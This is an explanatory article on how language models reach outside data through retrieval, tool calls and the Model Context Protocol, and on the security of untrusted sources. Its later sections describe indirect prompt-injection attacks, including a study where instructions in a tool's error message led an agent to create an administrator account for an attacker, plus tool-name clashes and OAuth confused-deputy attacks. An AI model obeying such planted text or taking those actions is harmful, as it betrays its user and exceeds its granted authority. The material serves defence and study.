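# How AI models get outside data through tools, and the security risks of untrusted sources

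## Why do language models need outside data, and how do they get it?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece from the text before it. Developers train a model on a very large body of text and then build it into products such as ChatGPT or Claude, where it receives more material while it runs, such as search results, company documents, database records, emails, and web pages. Outside data is any of this material that was not in the model's training data and that neither its user nor its developer wrote. Developers now usually connect models to these sources through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024.

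Outside data makes language models far more useful but also exposes them to attack. Strangers write much of this data, and the model reads it in the same stream of text as its user's instructions. An attacker can therefore plant a sentence in a web page or email that changes what the model writes or, if the model can send messages and run programs, what it does.

### Training, tokens and the context window

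The unit that a model predicts is the token, a word or part of a word. English tokens mostly match words. Other languages break up more finely: Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a university textbook, count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes

p(next token | all tokens so far; θ)

for every possible next token. Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer.

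Training changes θ a little each time the model mispredicts a word of its training text. After training, θ stays fixed, and so does what the model has learned about the world. This is why models have cutoff dates. Anthropic distinguishes the date a model's training data ends from an earlier date up to which its knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the training data ended in July 2025, and the earlier date was January 2025. The gap probably exists because people keep writing about an event for months after it happens, so the training data contains less about the last months before the cutoff.

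Besides events after its cutoff, a model lacks private material such as medical records, personal email or a firm's internal documents, which should never have been in its training data. It also can't dependably recall facts that were. Dahl and colleagues, whose 2024 results Jurafsky and Martin report, found that the models they tested invented answers to between 69% and 88% of questions about the law. Those models are long out of date, but a wrong answer from memory can still read as confidently as a right one, and it comes with no source to check. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), which announced the company's first connections between its chatbot and outside services, described the missing information as "too recent, too personal, or too specific" for training data.

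Retraining a model for every new fact would be slow and expensive, so applications put the fact into the context window instead. The context window is the single sequence of text (and encoded images) that a model reads before producing its next output. It holds the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's question, the conversation so far and any outside data. Adding a paragraph to it leaves θ unchanged but changes the condition in the formula above, and therefore the probability of every later token. A model with no record of last night's election result will very likely name the winner if its context contains a news report of the result. The effect is temporary, because the next conversation starts without the report.

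These windows have grown. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) introduced a version of GPT-3.5 with room for 16,000 tokens, or about 20 pages. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists 1 million tokens for every current Claude model, which is about 555,000 to 750,000 words by Anthropic's conversions, depending on the model. Even so, most collections are too big to paste in whole, and filling the window costs $4 in input charges each time on Claude Opus 5.5, so something still has to select what goes in.

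### Retrieval-augmented generation

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the standard method of choosing which outside text to give a model. Software searches a document collection for passages relevant to a question and places them in the context window before the model answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name and used Wikipedia as its collection.

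Software prepares the documents once, starting by splitting each one into passages, because a whole article is usually too long and covers too many topics to match against one question. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. That is about two billion words, or about three thousand times what fits in today's largest Claude context window. A second, smaller neural network, called the encoder, then turns each passage into an embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The software stores these vectors in an index.

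When a question arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector too, and the software scores each passage by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the question's vector, d is the passage's vector, q · d is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |q| and |d| are their lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

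Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but this example uses two. Suppose someone asks in what year *The Magic Flute* had its premiere, and the encoder places the question at (1, 0). A passage on the opera's first performance lies at (0.8, 0.6), and a passage on how craftsmen make flutes lies at (0, 1). All three vectors have length 1, so the scores are 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8 and 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, and the opera passage ranks first. When lengths differ, dividing by length can change the ranking. A passage at (3, 4) has a raw product of 3 with the question, which would put it above the opera passage, but its length is 5, so its cosine is only 0.6. Lewis and colleagues ranked by the raw product, which gives the same order as the cosine whenever all the passage vectors have the same length.

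The software keeps the k best passages, often five or ten, and in the basic recipe that Jurafsky and Martin give, it pastes them above the question with a line telling the model to answer from these texts. The model then generates "1791", perhaps with a citation. Lewis and colleagues combined their passages differently. Their system ran the model on each retrieved passage separately and averaged the results:

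p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

The sum is over the top k passages, and each passage's weight grows with the exponential of its score. In the toy example, the weights are 0.69 and 0.31. If the model gives "1791" a probability of 0.9 with the opera passage and 0.1 with the flute-making passage, the combined probability is 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.1, or about 0.65.

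Older search engines match words instead of meanings, so they miss passages that answer the question in different words. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Lewis and colleagues' system gave exactly the right answer 44.0% of the time with learned vectors and 31.8% with word matching. Word matching did slightly better on a fact-checking task, probably because the claims were full of proper names. Neither search method measures whether a passage is true or who wrote it.

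Another experiment by Lewis and colleagues shows how much the answer depends on the retrieved text. They built one index from Wikipedia in December 2016 and another from December 2018, listed 82 world leaders who had changed in between, and asked the same model who held each office. With the matching index, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly. With the wrong index, those figures fell to 12% and 4%. They had not retrained the model, so the difference came from the documents. They presented this as an advantage, which it is when the people maintaining the collection are honest, but anyone else who can edit the collection can change the model's answers in the same way. Their model was small by present standards and trained to use retrieved passages, so the experiment does not show how readily a current model gives up what it learned in training when a passage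 contradicts it.

### Tool calls and the agent loop

Basic RAG runs a search for every question, even when none is needed. With tool calls, the model decides whether to search. A model can only produce text, so to search or calculate, it writes a request in an agreed format, and ordinary software carries it out.

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) showed that a model could learn when to use tools largely from its own feedback. They had a model insert possible calls to a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a Wikipedia search and a question-answering system into ordinary text, then ran the calls. They kept a call only if seeing its result made the following words easier to predict, by at least a set margin, than seeing no call or a call without its result. They then trained the model on the text with the remaining calls. When the trained model writes a tool's name,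 an input and a special marker, the software pauses generation, runs the tool, inserts the result into the text and lets the model continue. On three tests of completing factual statements, the 6.7-billion-parameter model beat the best equivalent model without tools by 5 to 19 percentage points, and also beat GPT-3, which is about 25 times its size.

Commercial models adopted the same division of labour within months. OpenAI introduced function calling in June 2023. A developer describes the available functions to the model, such as one that takes a location and a temperature unit and returns the weather. When a user asks about the weather in Boston, the model outputs the function's name and the two values in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. The developer's program reads this output, queries the weather service and puts the reply, called the tool result, into the context window.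 The model then uses the reply to write its answer.

An agent is a model that software runs in a loop. The model calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next, until the task is done. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example from ReAct, a 2023 design by Yao and colleagues in which the model also writes out its reasoning between calls. In the example, the model is asked what device, other than the Apple Remote, can control the program that the remote was originally made for. The model searches for the Apple Remote and reads that the program was Front Row. It then searches for Front Row, but the tool finds no page with that title and suggests several similar ones, including "Front Row (software)". The model searches for that title and finds the answer, which is the keyboard function keys.

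The agent took the third search in this example from the tool's list of suggestions, which neither the user nor the developer had written. It could not have finished the job without acting on that text. An agent that never let outside text affect its next step would be useless, which is a large part of why the security problem is hard.

### Three kinds of source

The source of the text matters a good deal. In a curated collection, such as a company's product manuals, someone has chosen the documents and can remove a bad one. But the index can go out of date, because it holds only what its owner has put there. Collections also vary in how tightly they are curated. Wikipedia, for example, is well organized, but almost anyone can edit it.

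A live search gives a model current information, but it also potentially lets anyone who publishes on the web put text into the model's context window. ChatGPT's first browsing plugin relied on Microsoft's Bing to screen out unreliable and unsafe pages, and OpenAI limited the plugin to fetching pages, so it could not submit forms.

Private accounts, such as mailboxes and shared drives, hold the data their owners would least like to see leaked, but their contents aren't necessarily trustworthy. Anyone who has the address can send email to a mailbox, even if only its owner can read it. In 2023, OpenAI judged that the main risks of its plugin for searching personal and company files, notes and emails were authorization and privacy. That assessment is fair for notes the owner wrote, but it leaves out emails from strangers, which may be in the same index and match a question just as well.

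### From separate connectors to a common protocol

By the middle of 2023 the techniques all existed, but each vendor combined them differently. ChatGPT's plugins started with twelve outside companies, including Expedia, Slack and Zapier. Each plugin came with a file describing the service, and ChatGPT placed documentation for the enabled plugins in the model's context. Other companies opened plugin stores for their own platforms. Programming frameworks such as LangChain and LlamaIndex offered standard interfaces for tools. But according to *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* by Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), developers still had to handle login, data conversion and errors separately for each service, and a plugin made for one platform did not work on another.

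The number of custom connectors is the number of applications multiplied by the number of services, so five applications that each need to reach twenty services require a hundred. If all of them share one protocol, they need only twenty-five adapters. OpenAI had predicted in its plugin announcement that open standards would emerge, and the one that caught on came from a competitor, Anthropic. Its *Model Context Protocol* announcement offered a single standard to replace custom connectors, along with ready-made servers (programs that offer data and tools through the protocol) for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and other systems.

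### Basic security terms

Warnings came with the first tools. OpenAI's testers found ways for plugins released without safeguards to carry out prompt injection, and when the company launched function calling it cautioned that untrusted data in a tool's output could instruct the model to take unintended actions. It advised developers to use only trusted tools and to ask the user before any step with real-world effects. A common protocol makes it easier to add sources, and each source brings in more text of uncertain origin. In many MCP systems, according to *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of the protocol's security, data, tool descriptions and instructions share one context without strong isolation. Four terms are basic to the study of such attacks:

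- A *trust boundary* is a point where data or requests pass between parties that have different authority or reliability.
- In *direct prompt injection*, a user types instructions meant to override those of the application's developer.
- In *indirect prompt injection*, someone places instructions in outside data so that a model reading it follows them instead of its user's wishes.
- The *attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts, or of tested scenarios within a set number of attempts, in which the attacker reaches the goal. An attack that works on one try in ten has a rate of 10% per attempt, but about 65% within ten independent attempts.

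## How does the Model Context Protocol deliver data to a model?

MCP defines the messages between an application that runs a language model and the servers that supply it with tools and data. The model reads what the application places in its context window and writes requests for tools, much as in OpenAI's function calling. The application translates between this text and MCP messages, so the model never sends or receives those messages directly. Anthropic donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in 2025, according to the project's blog index, Model Context Protocol's *21 posts tagged mcp* (2026).

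### Hosts, clients and servers

The *host* is the application the user works in, such as Claude Desktop or a code editor. It runs the model and controls which MCP servers the model may use. Inside the host, a separate component called a *client* manages the connection to each server, so a host connected to mailbox, calendar and search engine servers runs three clients.

A server can run on the user's computer or on another machine. When Claude Desktop launches the filesystem server, which gives the model access to files, the server runs on the user's computer. Sentry, a service that tracks software errors, runs its server on its own platform, and hosts connect to it over HTTP, the protocol of the web. The Model Context Protocol documentation calls the filesystem server local and Sentry's server remote.

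The design keeps servers separate. According to the Model Context Protocol page on architecture, a server should receive only the information it needs and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the conversation history and combines what its clients bring in. A weather server therefore receives the name of the city the model asked about but nothing from the user's mailbox, unless the model includes it in the request. The model can do so because text from every connected server ends up in the same context window. Users want the model to be able to carry text between servers, because this lets it find a flight in an email and add it to a calendar.

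### Tools, resources and prompts

A server can offer three things, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification gives control of each to a different party.

| Feature | Who chooses it | What enters the context window | Who wrote that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools: functions to call | The model | Names, descriptions and input formats before any call; a tool result after each call | The server's developer; in results, also whoever wrote the underlying data |
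| Resources: data to read | The host | The content of a file or record, once the host attaches it | Whoever wrote the file or record |
| Prompts: templates for common tasks | The user | The completed template, once the user picks it | The server's developer, plus any details the user fills in |

A tool might search a database, send a message or create a file. Resources include documents and database layouts, and each has an address called a URI. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) page on resources, the host application determines how to use them. One host might show the user a list to pick from, while another might attach files automatically.

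Prompts often appear as slash commands or menu options. The user decides when to use a prompt, but the server defines its contents, according to the glossary of Zuplo, an API software company. Someone who picks "summarize this meeting" from a menu may never see the text that the command adds to the context. A server can also give the model general instructions for using its tools.

The protocol governs the exchange of this material, but the host application decides how to use its model and manage the context it receives (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Two hosts connected to the same server can therefore show their models different text.

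### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user has connected a weather server and asks whether to take an umbrella in Lisbon. The client and server exchange messages in JSON-RPC 2.0, a format in which one program asks another to run a named method. Each reply carries the id number of its request. The messages below are shortened and adapted from the weather example in *Tools*, a page of the Model Context Protocol specification of July 28, 2026. They omit the version details that every real request carries. The notes after the double slashes mark what the model reads and who wrote it.

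The client first asks the server what tools it has.

```jsonc
// The client writes this. The model does not read it.
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/list"}
```

The server replies with a list.

```jsonc
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "result": {
  "resultType": "complete",
  "tools": [{
    // THE MODEL READS these three fields.
    // The server's developer wrote them.
    "name": "get_weather",
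    "description": "Report the weather in a city right now",
    "inputSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {"city": {"type": "string"}},
      "required": ["city"]
    },
    // Software uses this field to check results.
    // The server's developer wrote it too.
    "outputSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "temperature": {"type": "number"},
        "conditions": {"type": "string"}
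      },
      "required": ["temperature", "conditions"]
    }
  }],
  "ttlMs": 300000,
  "cacheScope": "public"
}}
```

The description is the server's explanation of what a tool does. The input schema lists the values the tool accepts and their types, here a single text value called `city`. The host converts this list into the format its model expects and places it in the context window with the user's question. The model can't see the server's code, so it chooses a tool by its name, description and schema. Here it picks `get_weather` and supplies a city, and the client sends the call.

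```jsonc
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call", "params": {
  // The model wrote these two values. The server reads them.
  "name": "get_weather",
  "arguments": {"city": "Lisbon"}
}}
```

The host may first ask the user to approve the call, as the specification recommends for sensitive operations. The server receives the word "Lisbon" but not the question or the rest of the conversation. It looks up the weather and replies.

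```jsonc
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "result": {
  "resultType": "complete",
  // THE MODEL READS one or both of these fields; the host decides.
  // The server wrote them, using data from a weather service.
  "content": [{
    "type": "text",
    "text": "{\"temperature\": 14, \"conditions\": \"Light rain\"}"
  }],
  "structuredContent": {"temperature": 14, "conditions": "Light rain"},
  "isError": false
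}}
```

The host adds the result to the context, and the model advises the user to take an umbrella. The user wrote one sentence of what the model read, and the rest came from the host's developer, the server and the model's own earlier output.

If the tool had searched a mailbox, the result would have contained text written by whoever sent the emails. The standard fields don't record who wrote it. A server can add annotations giving the content's intended audience, priority and time of last change, but not its author. According to the November 2026 roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026), most implementers have not adopted these annotations, and the maintainers are considering whether to drop them.

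### What a result can contain

A single result can combine text, images, audio, whole files, and links to resources that the client can fetch later. A linked file's content enters the context only if the host fetches it. The file doesn't have to appear in the server's own list of resources, so a user can't rely on that list to show everything the server might supply.

A server's text can also reach the model through error messages from failed calls. If a model tries to book a flight for a past date, the server can reply that the date must be in the future and state today's date. The Model Context Protocol recommends that clients pass such messages to the model so that it can correct the call and try again.

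Structured content is the part of a result that software can check. If a tool has an output schema, the server must return data that fits it, and the client should verify that it does. The schema above requires the temperature to be a number, so a reply of "mild" would fail. However, three paragraphs of instructions to the model would pass in the `conditions` field, which accepts any string. A schema that allows only numbers, or words from a fixed list, would exclude such instructions, but it can't hold the free text of the emails, web pages and documents that people most want a model to read.

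A host could also check a result's structured content and then give the model a text version that it has not checked. The specification recommends that servers repeat structured content as text for older clients, but the two need not match word for word. In one of the specification's examples, the text is a sentence naming two users and the structured content is a list of their records. Server developers cannot know which form a given client will show the model, according to the August 2026 roadmap announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026). The maintainers say that the overlap has confused developers and led to diverging implementations, and they plan to redesign it. They aim to release the next version of the specification on March 30, 2027.

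### The July 2026 revision

MCP was very widely used by the time its current version came out on July 28, 2026. The release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits, the libraries programmers use to build clients and servers. The TypeScript and Python kits had each passed a billion total downloads. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, gave a monthly figure of more than 400 million, a fourfold increase that year. Claude's directory listed over 950 servers, which millions of people used every day. Automated systems download the same library repeatedly, so download counts are better evidence of growth than of the number of users.

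The revision mainly made remote servers easier to run at this scale. A busy service runs many copies of its server behind a load balancer, which spreads incoming requests among them. In the previous version, from November 2025, a client began with an opening handshake, and the server gave it a session ID to include in every later request. This tied the client to the copy that had issued the ID, according to the release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Operators had to send each client's requests back to the same copy and keep a shared store of sessions.

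The new version removes the handshake and the session. Each request carries the protocol version and a list of the features the client supports, so any copy of the server can answer it. A client can learn a server's features in advance by calling a new method, `server/discover`, which Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* requires every server to provide. The method and tool names also appear in the HTTP headers, so network equipment can route a request without reading its contents.

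#### Handles and questions to the user

Some tasks still need a server to keep data between calls. For example, a shop's server might have one tool that creates a shopping basket and another that adds items to it. The first tool now returns a *handle*, such as the basket number `bsk_a1b2c3`, in an ordinary tool result. The model includes the handle as an argument when it adds an item, and the server looks up the matching basket. The maintainers report that this works better than hidden session data because the model can see the handle and pass it from one tool to another, but they give no measurements. The model must copy the handle correctly, and a server that requires a login must check on every call that the caller is allowed to use that basket.

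A server may need to ask the user something partway through a call, such as whether to delete three files. Previously, it sent the question over a connection that both sides kept open. Under the new pattern, called *multi round-trip requests*, the server replies with the result type `input_required`, the question and a block of data recording its progress. The client asks the user, then resends the original call with the answer and the block of data attached. Any copy of the server can finish the job because the second request contains everything it needs. Servers may now ask such questions only while handling a request from the client; earlier versions recommended this but did not require it.

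#### Cached lists, MCP Apps and retired features

Clients can now store a server's tool list instead of requesting it each time. In the weather example, `ttlMs` sets the list's lifetime to 300,000 milliseconds (five minutes), and `cacheScope` allows different users to share the stored copy. Under the specification, servers should also list their tools in the same order every time. Model providers usually charge less for text that repeats the beginning of an earlier request, and a change in tool order would break that match.

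*MCP Apps*, an official extension, lets a server send an interactive page, such as a form or a chart, which the host displays inside the conversation. The host runs the page in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. Tools declare their page templates ahead of time so the host can inspect them. Anything the user does on the page goes through the same consent and audit steps as a tool call. Another extension, Tasks, lets the server respond to a request for a long job with a handle, which the client uses to check back until the job is finished.

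The maintainers also deprecated three older features, which will keep working for at least a year but which new software should not adopt:

- *Roots* let a host tell a server which folders to work in. Servers should now take folders from tool arguments, resource addresses or their own settings.
- *Sampling* let a server ask the host's model to generate text. A server that needs a model should now connect directly to a model provider.
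- *Logging* let a server send diagnostic messages through the protocol. Servers should now use ordinary logging tools.

Retiring sampling will eventually remove one way for a server to send its own text to the user's model. Otherwise, the revision changes little about what the model reads. Tool descriptions and results still enter the context window as before, and most of the security improvements are to authorization, the rules on who may connect to what.

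### Keeping bulk data out of the context window

A server with a hundred tools fills part of the context window before the user asks anything, and models tend to get worse at choosing tools as the list grows, according to Model Context Protocol. The maintainers are working on *progressive discovery*, in which a server first offers a few tools and reveals more as the conversation narrows.

Results add to the cost, because the model rereads the whole context each time it runs. Suppose that a hundred tool descriptions take 200 tokens each, or 20,000 in all, and that a task needs 20 calls, each returning 2,000 tokens. The model runs 21 times, once to write each call and once to write the answer. Leaving aside the question and the model's own output, it reads

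21 × 20,000 + 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 840,000 tokens

That costs about $3.36 at Claude Opus 5.5's price, before any discount for repeated text. Half of the total comes from reading the same tool descriptions 21 times.

The maintainers have drafted an extension for transferring files without passing their content to the model. In the design that Model Context Protocol (2026) described in November, the model asks to save a PDF, the client uploads the file directly to storage, and the model reads only the outcome. When a tool produces a file, the model might read "Exported q3-orders.csv." while the client downloads it. The user approves an upload before the host knows where the server will direct it, so a malicious server could have the file sent to an address it controls. The draft has not solved this problem, but it recommends that hosts keep a list of permitted destinations.

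#### Letting the model write a program

A more general solution is *code execution*, which Anthropic and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare have both introduced. The model writes one program that calls all the tools it needs, instead of requesting them one at a time. The host runs the program in a sandbox where each MCP tool is available as a function, and only the program's final output enters the context. In the example above, the model would run twice. If the program and its output took 1,000 tokens together, the model would read about 41,000 tokens in total instead of 840,000.

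*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes the process in four phases, using the example of a spreadsheet file of several gigabytes. After the user asks for summary statistics, the agent looks through the available servers and loads only the tool definitions it needs. The model then writes a program that reads the file, filters the rows and calculates the statistics. The program runs in the sandbox, and the model checks whether the output answers the question. If the program fails, the model reads the error message and tries a new version, up to a set limit.

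They compared this code execution design with ordinary tool calling on 34 tasks from MCP-Bench, which uses real MCP servers. The tasks covered ten servers, including ones for weather, mathematics, Wikipedia and Reddit, and were run with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Code execution used fewer tokens, less time and fewer turns with every model and combination of servers. It usually needed one turn, while ordinary tool calling often took dozens. The token savings were largest on tasks that involved two or three servers. A few runs were unusually slow, mostly because the agent spent a long time searching for tools.

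Result quality was about the same on most tasks. Code execution did worse on some tasks that needed three servers, typically because the program left out a condition that an agent working step by step could have noticed and handled. Ordinary calling was also sometimes better for open-ended work with text from Wikipedia or Reddit, where each result affects what to look for next. Only four tasks used three servers, and the quality gap may well have narrowed since, because current models write much better code than the three models tested. The token savings should last longer, since they come from leaving intermediate data out of the context.

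#### New risks from generated code

Code execution has a security advantage in principle, because instructions hidden in one row of a huge file can't influence a model that reads only the total. But the data may go straight into a running program, which can insert it into a database query or a system command without the model seeing it. Felendler and colleagues listed 16 classes of attack on this design and tested four, using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and a database that controlled access to doors.

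One attack planted an instruction in a file that the agent read while looking for tools. The agent then reversed the condition in its query, so a request for the people with access to door C returned entries for the other doors. In another attack, a misleading tool description caused the agent to fail and rewrite its program in an endless loop. A third used a tool that was supposed to return a named person's passkey but returned someone else's. The program used the wrong passkey in its next query and listed the wrong person's doors, even though the code looked correct.

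The fourth attack did the most damage. A tool returned a valid description of the database and then an error message containing instructions. The agent read the message to fix its program. The new version created an administrator account for the attacker and gave that account access to the doors before running the user's query. None of the four attacks had to break out of the sandbox, because the agent was allowed to take each step.

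Felendler and colleagues report that the passkey and error-message attacks affected only code execution. They argue that an ordinary MCP agent does not turn error messages into actions. This result probably depends more on their test agents than on the protocol. The specification recommends passing a tool's error messages to the model so it can try again, and a model that makes its calls one by one can also follow an instruction in an error or copy a wrong passkey into its next request. Their argument about speed and oversight is stronger. A person can step in between failed attempts when an agent calls tools one at a time, but an agent that rewrites and reruns its own program may finish before anyone looks.

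## Where are the trust boundaries, and what guards each one?

Requests and data in an MCP system cross four trust boundaries: between the user and the host, between the host and each MCP server, between a server and the source it reads, and between servers whose text shares one context window. Each boundary has a check that protects it only partly.

| Boundary | What crosses it | What checks it | What the check cannot establish |
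|---|---|---|---|
| User and host | Requests and approvals; answers and confirmation prompts | Login to the host; the user's chance to refuse a tool call | That the user read the prompt, or that the call serves the user's request |
| Host and MCP server | Tool lists, calls, results and access tokens | Encryption and login, on remote servers that require it; for a local server, the user's approval of the command that starts it | That the server's tools do what their descriptions promise |
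| MCP server and source | Queries, web addresses and the data that comes back | The server's own login with the source; its checks on addresses and inputs | Who wrote the data, and whether it is true or harmless |
| One server and another in the same context window | Text that the model copies from one server's result into a call to the other | Separate connections; the user's approval, if the host asks for it | Why the model copied the text |

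At the boundary between user and host, the Model Context Protocol recommends, but doesn't require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. It makes the same recommendation for showing a tool's inputs before the host sends them, so that the user can notice private data about to leave. An agent that makes twenty calls may ask for approval twenty times, and the Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), an industry group's catalogue of threats, warns that users come to approve prompts by reflex. Even an attentive user usually sees only the proposed call, not the sentence in a web page that led the model to propose it.

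The boundary between servers has the weakest check, because separate connections don't stop the model from copying text from one server to another. Two servers may also both offer a tool named `search`, and the names servers give themselves may clash too, so the host has to add its own labels to tell the tools apart. The US National Security Agency (NSA) reported in its May 2026 guidance on MCP that clients often lack strict rules for resolving such clashes, which can let a malicious server's tool replace a genuine one.

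### Knowing the server does not reveal the author

Authentication identifies a server, but not the author of the text it returns. For example, an otherwise trustworthy site can return malicious instructions inside third-party material such as user comments. Google warns of these "contaminated outputs" in its guidance on WebMCP, a related proposal that lets web pages offer tools to an agent in the browser (Chrome for Developers, 2026).

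Suppose a shopper's agent asks a shop's website for reviews of a kettle. The browser confirms that it has reached the real shop, the shop confirms the shopper's login, and the tool returns the stored reviews. A stranger wrote one of the reviews and included a sentence addressed to AI agents. Every check between host and server passes, because nobody has impersonated anyone and no software has malfunctioned.

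Stronger authentication would not change this. The NSA recommends adding cryptographic signatures to MCP messages, which would prove that the shop sent the reviews and that nobody altered them in transit. But the signature would also cover the stranger's sentence. The shop could add each reviewer's username, but the model would read it as more text in the same sequence, and a username does not show whether the reviewer is honest. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (Trail of Bits, 2026) therefore treats any tool that adds arbitrary data to the chat history as a route for prompt injection, including tools that fetch web pages or attach PDFs.

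Chrome for Developers advises site owners to set a label, `untrustedContentHint`, on tools that return users' comments or other outside material, so that an agent can treat the output with more suspicion. The label is useful, but it applies to a whole tool. If one tool returns both a shop's own product details and a stranger's comment, both get the same warning. The label also works only if the owner remembers to set it.

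The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) calls this problem *resource content poisoning* and lists it among the threats specific to MCP. That seems too narrow, since it can happen in any application that puts retrieved text into a context window.

### How a server checks who is asking

The protocol is much better at controlling who may connect to what. Remote servers that restrict access use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one application limited access to an account on another service without sharing a password. Agentic AI Foundation gives the example of a desktop assistant that needs documents from a file store. The assistant is the client, the file store is the MCP server, and an *authorization server*, which another organization may run, handles the user's consent and issues access tokens, which are strings that the client presents with each request.

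Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the exchange, which runs as follows in simplified form:

1. The assistant sends the file store a request without a token. The file store refuses it, points to a page that names its authorization server, and lists the permission required, such as `files:read`.
2. The assistant looks up the authorization server's details and records its official identifier, called the *issuer*.
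3. The assistant generates a one-time secret and opens the user's browser at the authorization server. The request includes a hash of the secret (a scrambled form that nobody can reverse), the permission wanted and, in a field named `resource`, the file store's address.
4. The user logs in and approves. The authorization server sends the browser back to the assistant with a code.
5. The assistant sends the code and the original secret to the authorization server, which replies with an access token. A thief who intercepted only the code could not use it.
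6. The assistant attaches the token to every request, and the file store checks that the token is valid, that it is for the file store, and that it permits the operation.

This whole procedure is optional. A public weather service, for example, may not need to identify its callers. Servers that a host starts on the user's computer skip the procedure and take any credentials they need from that computer's settings.

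#### Scopes

A permission such as `files:read` is a *scope*. If the assistant later tries to edit a document, the file store rejects the request and identifies the missing scope, `files:write`, and the assistant asks the user to approve a new token that includes both. Starting with few scopes limits what a thief can do with a stolen token. According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, servers often lose this benefit by publishing every scope they have or by using catch-all scopes. The rules for clients make publishing every scope worse, because when a server's refusal doesn't specify a scope, the client requests all the published ones. It does this because a general-purpose client has no way to determine which ones it needs.

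Scopes limit the kind of operation, not the reason for it. A token for `files:read` lets the assistant open the report the user asked about or, following instructions on a web page, the user's tax returns.

#### Tokens for one server only

Suppose the user has also connected a malicious weather server that uses the same authorization server. If the file store accepted any token from that authorization server, the weather server could use the token it received from the assistant to read the user's files. The `resource` field prevents this by tying each token to one MCP server. The client must always send the field, and the MCP server must reject tokens issued for any other server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that the binding works only if the authorization server supports it.

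MCP servers often call other services. The file store, for instance, might keep its documents with a cloud company. The specification forbids the file store to pass the assistant's token to that company and requires it to obtain a separate one. A company that accepted forwarded tokens might record the wrong party in its logs. A thief with a stolen token could also copy data through an MCP server that forwards tokens without checking them.

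#### Checking the issuer

An assistant with many connections uses many authorization servers, and an attacker may run one of them. In a *mix-up attack*, the assistant starts a login with the attacker's server, which redirects the user's browser to a legitimate one. The user sees a familiar login page and approves. The legitimate server issues a code, but the assistant handles the code as if it came from the attacker's server and sends it there to exchange for a token. The one-time secret doesn't protect against this, because the assistant sends that to the attacker too.

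The July 2026 revision added a check against this. An authorization server should now include its name when it returns a code, and the client must compare that name with the issuer it recorded in step 2. In the attack, the two differ, so the client discards the code. Including the name is still only a recommendation, so if an honest authorization server neither includes it nor advertises that it does, the client proceeds without the check. According to the Model Context Protocol specification, a later version is expected to make the name mandatory.

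### The confused deputy

A *confused deputy* is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. MCP servers that act as go-betweens are prone to a well-known OAuth version of this problem.

Suppose Ana's assistant reaches her calendar through a proxy, an MCP server that passes requests to a calendar company. The company treats every request from the proxy as coming from one client, `calendar-proxy`, whichever assistant sent it. When Ana first connects, the company asks whether `calendar-proxy` may read her calendar. She agrees, and the company stores a cookie in her browser so it doesn't have to ask again.

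An attacker then registers a new client with the proxy, calls it `free-planner`, and gives the attacker's own website as the address to which the proxy should return codes. The attacker sends Ana a link that starts a login for this client. The requests in the two cases compare like this:

| Field | When Ana connects her assistant | When Ana clicks the attacker's link |
|---|---|---|
| Client named in the request to the proxy | `ana-assistant` | `free-planner` |
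| Where the proxy will send its code | Ana's assistant | The attacker's website |
| Client named in the proxy's request to the calendar company | `calendar-proxy` | `calendar-proxy` |
| Where the company will send its code | The proxy | The proxy |

The calendar company receives the same request both times. The second time, it finds the cookie, skips the consent screen and sends the proxy a code. The proxy exchanges that code for a calendar token, then issues its own code and sends it through Ana's browser to the address that `free-planner` registered. The attacker exchanges this second code for access to the proxy and can now read Ana's calendar, although Ana only clicked one link and saw no consent screen. The one-time secret doesn't prevent this, because the attacker started the login and chose the secret.

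The attack depends on the shared client name, registration that is open to anyone, the cookie, and a proxy that does not ask for consent itself. The Model Context Protocol requires proxies to ask. Before contacting the calendar company, the proxy must check whether Ana has approved this client. If she hasn't, it must show her a page with the client's name, the access it is requesting and the address that will receive the code. Ana would then at least see that something called `free-planner` was requesting access to her calendar.

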